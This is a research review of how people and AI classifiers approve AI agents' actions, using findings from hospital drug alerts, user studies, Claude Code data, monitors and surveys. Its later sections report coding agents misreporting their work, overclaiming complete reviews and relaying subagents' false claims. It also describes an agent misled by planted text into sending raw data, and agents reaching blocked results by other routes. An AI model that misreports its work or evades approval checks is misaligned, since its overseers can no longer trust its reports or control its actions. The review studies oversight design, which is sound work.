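Hard stops can block treatment that a patient needs. In a randomised trial at two hospitals in Philadelphia, some doctors received a nearly hard stop when they combined the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic. These doctors dropped the order after 57 percent of alerts, compared with 14 percent for doctors who received the standard warning. The researchers ended the trial early because the nearly hard stop had delayed urgent treatment for four patients. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, classify these delays as unintended consequences that did not lead to a harmful outcome. A hard stop lowers the unsafe approval rate, but it also lowers the legitimate approval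 rate when its rule omits a needed exception.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston weakened the distinctions between its alert tiers in 2015, when it replaced its record system. The old software blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, required doctors to give a reason for overriding moderate alerts, and showed mild alerts without interrupting. In the new software, every alert interrupted the doctor, and the tiers differed only in colour, icon and label. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100 to 8.4 percent, and of moderate ones from 29.3 to 7.5 percent. The new system also issued more than five times as many interrupting alerts, many of them less important, but this does not explain the whole decline, since acceptance of alerts about one common pair, an antidepressant and a stomach drug, also fell from 29.6 to 8.9 percent.

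The hospital then hid the mildest tier, which halved the number of alerts. Acceptance rose only from 9.1 to 12.7 percent for the most severe tier and from 6.9 to 9.2 percent for the middle one. The number of alerts therefore seems to explain only a small part of the drop. The loss of hard stops and required reasons probably mattered more, though the new software also showed alerts later, when doctors were about to sign, and let them dismiss a whole batch with one click. A coloured label on its own did little to draw doctors' attention to the most severe alerts.

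The gradient is even steeper in records from a hospital in Shanghai. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's software flagged in 2024.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions not issued |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1.0% |
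| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.9% |

The levels covered different kinds of mistakes, so the prescriptions themselves may explain some of the difference. The results also depended heavily on what counted as a mistake. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray, and the number of flagged prescriptions for it rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. At the warning level, a pharmacist who was online could review the doctor's reason, but the software issued the prescription if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds. If an AI agent also treats silence as approval, its supervisor can block an action only while he is watching the screen.

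### How to read an override

Doctors may accept few warnings because many warnings are unnecessary. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 alerts labelled "very severe". When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of cases. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner triggered about half of the alerts. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Not all overrides are appropriate, however. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), the share that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent.

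A rise in the acceptance rate can also mislead. In 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that doctors then accepted 3.9 percent of the remaining interaction alerts, up from 2.1 percent for both levels together. These figures cover orders that set off a single alert, and the number of accepted interaction alerts among them fell from 398 to 175. Doctors may have accepted severe alerts just as often before the change, in which case the rate rose only because the alerts they accepted less often were gone. Acceptance of other alerts did not rise, staying at 7.7 percent for duplicate drugs and falling from 21.4 to 17.9 percent for allergies.

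Warnings often improve prescribing. Bell and colleagues found a benefit in 58 of 69 studies, although most of the studies fell short on quality. The randomised trials, which were more rigorous, showed a benefit less often (8 of 13) than the other studies (50 of 56). Few studies looked at what happened to patients.

Adding evidence to a warning may not help if the doctor has already learned to dismiss it. In a six-month randomised trial with 1,029 outpatient doctors, some received the usual alerts about drug combinations that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The others received alerts that also showed the patient's latest potassium level and a measure of kidney function, which indicate who is most at risk. For high-risk patients, doctors accepted 15.3 percent of the alerts with laboratory results and 16.8 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For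 patients at normal risk, the results lowered acceptance from 18.6 to 14.6 percent, possibly because some doctors used them to dismiss unnecessary warnings. Even with the results, doctors accepted alerts for high-risk patients hardly more often than for those at normal risk.

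## Experiments on approving the actions of AI agents

People who approve AI agents' actions have had less time than doctors to get used to dismissing warnings. Researchers have only recently begun to test what an approval prompt should contain. In the most direct test, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed people the same requests in four formats (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*).

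Hossain and colleagues were interested in actions that look harmless on their own. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the auditor summary totals only. Some steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but misleading text in a document has led the agent to fill the file with the raw invoice data. They call this a cumulative violation, because only the earlier steps reveal it. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

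### Four formats for one request

The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 for each format. After two practice cases, each person approved or denied 12 requests, six of which broke the user's rules, for a total of 960 decisions. The second and third formats each contain everything in the one before, and the fourth rearranges the facts of the third.

| What the supervisor sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
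|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Also the exact arguments, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The last format quotes the user's restriction at the top and puts a sentence about the combined effect just above the buttons. For the invoices, the supervisor reads there that the agent built the attachment from raw rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The format also highlights the log entries the sentence is based on so the supervisor can check them. It leaves the supervisor to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

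People shown the consequence format approved 24.2 percent of the unsafe requests and 85.8 percent of the legitimate ones. Greater caution alone does not explain this result. If people shown the short description had refused more requests at random until they approved only 24.2 percent of the unsafe ones, they would have approved only about 40 percent of the legitimate ones.

Most of the improvement came from adding evidence. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first format and the third, and by another 8.3 points when the same facts were put in a better order. The second fall was from 39 unsafe approvals to 29, out of 120 each. After allowing for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated it at 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or slight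 harm. The gain in comprehension is just as uncertain (5.1 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 14.8). The time saved is a little more certain (5.4 seconds, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0). The researchers did not preregister their analyses and describe them as exploratory.

The third format also added both the user's restriction and the history, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The first two formats left out the restriction, which people needed to judge the request. A supervisor who had set the restriction himself would often remember it, so he might gain less from the longer prompt than these volunteers did.

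Organising the facts helped with some kinds of request but not others. Unsafe approvals fell from 29 to 22 out of 80 for cumulative violations and from 10 to 7 out of 40 for local ones. But when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either format. These groups are small and overlap, though Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a file that passed through several others.

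The volunteers also saw only correct sentences. In a working system, a monitor has to produce them, and Hossain and colleagues built one that tracks what the agent does to each file and never reads the agent's own account. It caught 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless cases. Of the 80 cumulative violations, it caught 69, but only 51 when part of the record was missing and 30 when the researchers removed the comparison with the user's restriction. Nobody has yet tested how often people notice when such a sentence is wrong. Hossain and colleagues consider that test a necessary next experiment.

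### When better organisation can help

Adding evidence can let a reader distinguish cases that previously looked the same. The short description was identical for a file of totals and a file of raw data, so even a careful reader could not have told them apart from it. Reorganising a log adds no information, so it can only help by saving the reader effort or preventing oversights.

That benefit varies with the task. Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck found none when medical students answered questions with the report in front of them. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, found one when eight people answered questions about long agent runs, such as how an agent had spent its time. With the new display, which offered the same categories of information as the old one, people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93 percent right instead of 80. One person's score of 50 percent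 with the old display accounts for part of the gap in accuracy. Good organisation probably helps more with an agent's log than with a radiology report, because the log is far longer. But the answers to these questions were in the log, and finding an answer is easier than judging whether an action is acceptable.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with an agent on tasks with a hidden defect, such as an error in adding up a customer's charges. In 35 of 71 attempts, they obtained evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 of these they recognised the defect. In 36 of the 41 failures, they never obtained the evidence, so a format that showed it to them could have helped with most of the failures.

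AI models that monitor other agents seem to have the opposite problem. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) examines why three such monitors failed. In two of its tests, the monitor already had the evidence it needed in 72 to 81 percent of failures but misjudged it. The difference may arise because the monitors received a selection of the record, whereas the people in *Looks Fine to Me* had to look for evidence themselves. More evidence would do little to help a reader who misjudges the evidence already shown. The researchers propose experiments that keep the evidence fixed and vary how it is organised, as Hossain and colleagues did for people in their last step.

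A new display can also change users' attitudes without much change in their understanding. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), eight developers had a live map of a software project beside their chat with a coding agent, and another eight had only the chat. Both groups finished all the tasks, and their main scores for understanding the project were similar. The developers with the map reported higher mental demand and less trust in the agent. Lower trust could be an improvement if the agent deserved less trust, but the experiment was too small to settle this.

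### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They mostly judged results the agent had already produced, not actions waiting for approval.

The first study used the existing display, which lists every step with summaries in between. One task was to compare the price of annual passes to an aquarium with the price of day tickets for a family. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, according to the log, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed this, although the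 cart contained only two.

In the second study, the researchers tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the summary and 65 percent with the checklist. The checklist also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task against six and a half for the others. Each display came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of these differences. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes a related problem. Overseeing an agent narrowed people's attention to the path it had chosen, although it also helped them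 avoid manipulative web designs.

Only the third study compared a new display with the old one on equal terms. The new display added the checklist to the full log and linked each requirement to the relevant steps. Each person judged four results with each display, and half of the results were wrong. The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations, and treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

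| | Old display | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to judge, when people found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when people missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgments out of 48 with the old display and 37 out of 48 with the new one. The published averages also imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display. Both extra correct judgments came from accepting right results, so the equivalent of the unsafe approval rate stayed at 46 percent, but people were more confident about their dangerous mistakes with the new display. The interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero, so a larger study is needed to confirm it.

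Hossain and colleagues found that confidence matched accuracy somewhat better after they reorganised the evidence. This may be because the consequence format gave no verdict and drew on a record that the agent had not written, whereas the Microsoft checklist put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. A tick is a label with two values, and one from the agent can hide the error that the supervisor is looking for. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suspect that the ticks raised confidence.

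People in the third study could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Redoing every task would also be unrealistic in daily work, since it would make the agent unnecessary.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on approval. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode lets an AI classifier decide on commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

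Only 143 of the testers (13.6 percent) stopped the command. The rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers whose sessions contained many prompts may have differed from the start, for instance by working faster.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped 6 that it allowed. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either would have refused a safe one. Anthropic used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were working in an artificial environment and had little to lose from a bad approval, but they were being paid for a task, knew they were being evaluated, and missed a command that was meant to be easy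 to recognise.

The experiment did not vary the format of the prompt, so it provides no evidence on whether a more detailed prompt would have helped. It does show that displaying the dangerous command word for word was not enough. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, showing the exact arguments lowered unsafe approvals by almost 12 points, but those volunteers' only task was to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were interrupted by the prompts during other work.

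### Rules by category and richer replies

One way to reduce interruptions is to let people decide in advance which actions an agent may take. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user asked, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond that, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

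People in one group approved or denied every action. Those in a second group decided only on the actions that an AI model referred to them. Those in the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Design | Actions beyond the request that went ahead | Prompts per person |
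|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 40.3% | 18.0 |
| A model chooses which actions to refer | 46.1% | 10.0 |
| Standing rules for four categories | 60.4% | 10.9 |

The four categories are a coarse code for the agent's actions, and three of them covered both required and excessive actions. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked an unwanted lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. This probably helps explain why people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which meant they had to make most of the decisions themselves, one at a time.

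They then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided on everything. Part of the gap may come from selection, because people who had chosen "never" for a category no longer received its prompts. But the total in the table includes the actions that "never" blocked, and it is still the worst of the three. People who had written rules may have felt protected by them and examined the prompts less closely. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

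Participants reported high control in all three designs, including the one in which most of the excessive actions went ahead. A supervisor's feeling of control is therefore as poor a measure as his preference for a layout. Some of the excessive actions were mild, and people may have approved them because they wanted them. For example, almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

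The categories would have been more useful if people could have narrowed them. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) expanded the user's choice of replies rather than the agent's report. When an agent wants to search a folder, the user can allow searches in that folder only, and the software asks again if the agent tries to search elsewhere. An ordinary "always allow" would cover every later search with the same tool, including searches of private files. In a study, 16 participants gave narrow lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as they gave broad ones in the ordinary design, and 15 preferred the new prompts.

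Four of the twelve people in the first Microsoft study had asked for a similar way to propose an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting. Li and colleagues' count of narrow permissions is better evidence than the stated preference because it records what people did. However, more frequent use of narrow permissions does not show that people choose the right boundary.

### Reports of what a command actually did

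Even the exact text of a command can be a coarse label for its effect. The same clean-up command may delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because what it deletes depends on a script in the project folder. In 31 of the 290 user reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

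In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system called Caper that runs an agent's command before asking for approval. Caper copies the agent's working environment, cuts off the copy's network access and runs the command there. It then writes a short report listing the files the command changed, the protected files it read and the connections it attempted. If the approver agrees, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason. The approver is an AI model, so the experiment measures how useful the evidence is to a model, not to a person.

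To test this, the researchers wrote 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe version with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool, so an approver that reads only the text cannot tell the two apart.

| What the approver reads | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
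| Also the effects that the model predicts | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the effects that Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When shown observed effects, the approver blocked the harmful command in 84.3 percent of the dangerous tasks. Showing predicted effects instead prevented slightly more harm, but the approver still blocked most of the safe twins. A prediction that something might go wrong applies to both twins, so it doesn't help the approver distinguish them the way an observation does. An "expected effects" field filled in by the agent may therefore do little to help a supervisor tell good actions from bad, even if it makes him more cautious.

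Caper's report is richer than the command but much coarser than the full record. On a second set of 682 tasks, its median length was 0.9 kilobytes, against 62.5 for the raw trace of what the computer did. Removing the lines that showed changes to file contents raised harm from 7.8 to 13.7 percent.

Adding more context did not help. When the approver saw only the command and its observed effects, 1.0 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked none of the safe twins. When it also saw the whole conversation, 7.8 percent ended in harm and it blocked 1.0 percent of the twins. A weaker model used the evidence less well. With the evidence, it blocked 4.9 percent of the safe twins instead of 53.9 percent, but harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 percent of the dangerous tasks. This increase, from 26 tasks to 34, could be chance, but it suggests a risk that evidence makes a weak approver more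 permissive without making it better at spotting danger.

Anthropic's figure of 89 percent comes from a test with visibly dangerous commands, whereas the danger in Wu and colleagues' tasks was inside the tool. When they ran Claude Code's auto mode on these tasks, with models from other companies as the agent and the classifier, 62.7 percent ended in harm. This fell to 6.9 percent when they replaced auto mode's built-in check with Caper and kept the same models.

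Some actions can't be rehearsed this way. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the copied environment, and a tool may behave differently the second time or detect that it is being tested.

### Rare dangers, repetition and expertise

The experiments with people differ so much in their set-up that their rates of unsafe approval are not comparable.

| Experiment | Who decided | Cases that they should have stopped | Decisions per person | Share of those cases that they let through |
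|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers from social media | 6 of 12 | 12 | 24–55%, by format |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Technology employees | 4 of 8 | 8 | 46% with either display |
| Yan, approval of every action | People outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 18 | 40% |
| Anthropic | Professional testers | 1 per session | Often dozens | 86% |

The testers had the most relevant experience and let the most through. But they also encountered danger least often and faced the most distraction, so this does not mean that expertise is harmful. None of the four experiments compared experts with beginners on the same requests. An expert might need less explanation of a command, or be quicker to assume that it is routine.

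The share of unsafe requests affects whether a richer format is worth using, even if people's behaviour stays the same. Suppose 500 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people approve requests at the rates Hossain and colleagues measured. Moving from the short description to the consequence format would stop about 154 more unsafe requests and 29 more legitimate ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 are unsafe, it would stop 3 more unsafe requests and 58 more legitimate ones. At the median times in the experiment, reading the 1,000 requests would also take almost five hours longer. The consequence format could still be worth using if one bad approval means losing a customer database, but not if most of the unsafe actions are easy to reverse.

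People would probably behave differently if fewer requests were unsafe. Those who expect half of requests to be unsafe have a reason to read closely. Users of Claude Code, who approve 97 percent of prompts in ordinary use, have much less reason to do so, as do hospital doctors, most of whose drug alerts are unnecessary. The volunteers made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, so their results cannot show whether the benefit of a longer format lasts until the fiftieth prompt.

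A developer could use the detailed format only for requests that seem risky and a short format for the rest. The developer would then need a way to sort the requests, and a sorter that used only the tool and the recipient would classify the invoice file as routine. The sorter would need the same history that the detailed format shows the supervisor.

To measure the effect of format under realistic conditions, researchers would have to plant rare unsafe requests in long sessions and assign the formats at random. They would need many participants, because each session yields only one or two informative decisions. If Anthropic had divided its 1,053 testers between two formats, the experiment would have had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 13.6 to 20 percent in the share who stopped the command. With 20 people per format and one planted command each, researchers would probably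 have failed to detect even a doubling of that share.

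## Records of how people supervise deployed coding agents

Records of ordinary use cover far more approvals than any experiment, and people give these approvals while working on their own projects. But the records rarely show whether an approved action was harmful. The most detailed records come from Anthropic's Claude Code, which can ask the user to approve single commands and, in plan mode, a written plan before it edits any code.

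### Commands and plans

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of plans. This suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex and read plans more carefully.

People who read both equally carefully could produce the same two rates, because a plan contains many decisions. Suppose a user objects to 3 percent of single decisions and rejects a plan if he objects to any decision in it. If a plan contains 16 independent decisions, the chance that he objects to none is 0.97^16, or about 61 percent, so he rejects about 39 percent of plans.

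Plans may also be wrong more often because people ask for them for hard tasks. xAI's *Plan Mode*, a guide to a rival agent, recommends planning when requirements are unclear or changes are far-reaching, and advises against it for obvious fixes. If Claude Code's users do the same, they ask for plans on the tasks an agent is most likely to misunderstand.

Users can also reject a plan in order to revise it. In Anthropic's documentation, the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", and the user who picks it tells the agent what to change. If users eventually approve every plan, a rejection rate of 39 percent means they request about two rounds of changes for every three plans they approve.

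Other explanations are closer to Anthropic's. A plan describes the agent's proposed actions in ordinary language, while the effect of a command may depend on a script the user has never opened. A plan also comes before the agent has edited anything, so rejecting it wastes little work. More is also at stake in approving a plan, because one approval option lets the agent carry it out without routine prompts.

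| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Plans are easier to judge | Plant the same mistake in plans and in commands, and compare how often people notice it |
| Choices are still open | Show the same plan to some users before the work starts and to others halfway through |
| Plans are more often wrong | Have experts grade random plans and commands without knowing what the user decided |
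| Rejecting is a way of editing | Record what users type after a rejection, and whether they approve the next version |

The last test can be done with the logs alone. If most rejections turn out to be edits, designers may need to give people a better way to reply, and a longer report might add little.

### Leaving the approval prompt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets these differences as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

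The figures don't measure how closely users watch their agents. An agent that never pauses for approval probably does more in each turn, which gives users more to interrupt. Users made about a third of interruptions to supply missing context or corrections, but 17 percent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. They also interrupt only after the agent has started, which is soon enough for an edit they can undo but too late if the agent has deleted a database. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions it sampled from its public API were irreversible.

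Other users keep the prompts but write standing rules that approve some commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5 percent allow every shell command and another 43 percent allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is much the same. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule lets the agent do almost anything if these are shares of all active users, or about half if they are shares of the rule-writers. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

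A standing rule is a very coarse label that the supervisor chooses. The rule "Bash(python:*)" approves every shell command that starts with "python", including one that runs the tests and one that runs a script to delete the customer database. Even "read-only" can be the wrong label, because some commands labeled read-only can start another program. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists this as a difficulty for permission systems.

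Such a rule is worse than the three risk levels in the checkout service example, because the agent can change an action's label without changing its effect. For example, it can delete a folder with a few lines of Python, which don't need approval, instead of a shell command, which does. It may do this without trying to avoid the approval prompt, since programmers often write small scripts for such jobs.

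According to Anthropic, when a user clicks "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code normally saves that approval for all future sessions in the same repository. An approval given for a harmless test run in March could let a destructive script run without a prompt in October.

People accept this for an understandable reason. Someone who approves 97 of every 100 prompts could avoid all 100 interruptions with a rule that approves everything. The rule would change only three decisions, but it would allow the three actions they would have stopped. In Yan's simulated day, people chose "ask" for most of their rules, but they had only 18 actions to supervise, whereas a developer may face hundreds of prompts a week.

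Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass its classifier, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Narrow rules, such as one for tools that tidy up code, still apply. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a similar classifier at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. This classifier can read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it, so it doesn't have to rely on the command's name. It blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and tells the agent why, and the agent often finds another way. Only about 7 percent of chats lead to an interruption, so the supervisor never learns of many of the blocked actions.

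### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review and whose account holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

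Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind the software flagged. Suppose it flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto-mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then have occurred in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto-mode sessions, so the rate would be slightly lower with manual approval. If the software flagged manual sessions more often than auto-mode sessions, the true gap would be larger than the published one.

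The users and their tasks probably differed too, since auto mode was not yet the default. Broad standing rules also stay in force under manual approval, so some of the harmful commands may have run without a prompt. If so, the comparison partly measures the rules people had written and is weaker evidence of how well they read prompts.

The grading is another weakness. Anthropic found that when its classifier let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. The model that graded the flagged sessions had to make a similar judgment. Anthropic published the comparison in the post that announced auto mode as the default, but did not give the number of sessions or a margin of error. The result is in the same direction as that of Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers, but it is weak evidence of how much safer auto mode is in ordinary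 use.

### Do careful code reviewers also check actions?

A developer who skims the prompts may plan to catch mistakes later by reviewing the finished code. That works for faults in the code, but not for commands that delete data or send a password to another server, since these may leave no trace in the code.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, November 2026) examines whether the two kinds of care go together, using a survey of developers who work with coding agents. The survey ran in August and September. Of the 203 people in the final sample, 124 came through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, a website for recruiting participants. Almost two-thirds lived in the United States, and half used agents every day. Participants reported how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review.

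Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the sample is too small to rule out that the first group was moderately less likely to do this.

The 61 percent is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes people who approve internet access without close review but check every deletion. For individual kinds of action, the share of all respondents who often approved without close review ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet and outside services. People seem to be somewhat more careful with riskier actions, but 21 percent is still a lot for an action that can expose a company's passwords.

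Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve actions unchecked in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands and access to sensitive data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The survey can't distinguish this from the simpler possibility that some people check everything.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

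These answers describe what people remember and are willing to admit. The survey did not ask about standing rules, such as pre-approval of all routine commands. Developers with such a rule see different prompts from those without one, so "often approves without close review" may mean different things for the two groups. The researchers discarded about three-quarters of the 492 submissions from social media and referrals, many because people had finished implausibly fast.

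Only 20 percent of the developers logged or audited what their agents did. The rest depend more on what their agents report afterwards.

### How often agents misreport their work

In the same survey, 41 percent said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found the same complaint in logs of 20,574 real sessions. They identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.6 percent of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early.

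That share rose between early 2025 and April 2026, although objections of all kinds became rarer. Part of the rise may come from the growing proportion of command-line sessions in the data, because misreporting made up more of the complaints in those sessions than in code editors. Within each type of session, the rise is not statistically significant.

Complaint logs miss false reports that nobody noticed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) therefore sampled 435 reports from real sessions, whether or not anyone had complained, and compared each with the log of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the reports.

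They also studied 339 such claims that agents had retracted or corrected when users challenged them. Over two-thirds overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the proposal it was supposed to update had not changed. Other errors were small, such as a report that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14 when it had grown to 10. The 37 percent is therefore not a rate of failed tasks. Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and less than six minutes of the agent's time, though a tenth of cases took more than half an hour.

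Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested newer models under controlled conditions. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code, in which they had hidden one to four defects. They instructed each agent to report how it had scoped its review. They used logs to check which files the agent had opened, and gave it credit for a file if it had seen even one line unique to that file.

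| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Hidden defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 76.8% |

The agent left at least one file unopened in 68 percent of runs, and its report was misleading in four out of five of those runs. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but people reading their reports at least knew that more checking was needed.

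The table also shows that a claim of completeness was weak evidence of a complete review in this test. Even if all 366 agents that opened every file claimed a complete review, only 47 percent of the 775 claims would have been true. Among all reviews, with or without such a claim, 32 percent were complete.

These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks that way because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies.

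An agent can also pass on another agent's false report. Coding agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic acknowledges that the model may relay subagents' claims without checking them. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents, the models covered more files. But when a review was still incomplete, the models failed to disclose this in the final report in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

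### Training agents to report their own failures

OpenAI has attributed false claims by its 2025 model o3 to the way the model was trained. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company found that its graders had rewarded attempts that only looked successful, which would teach a model to write reports that win approval. The company then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for reporting that it had failed.

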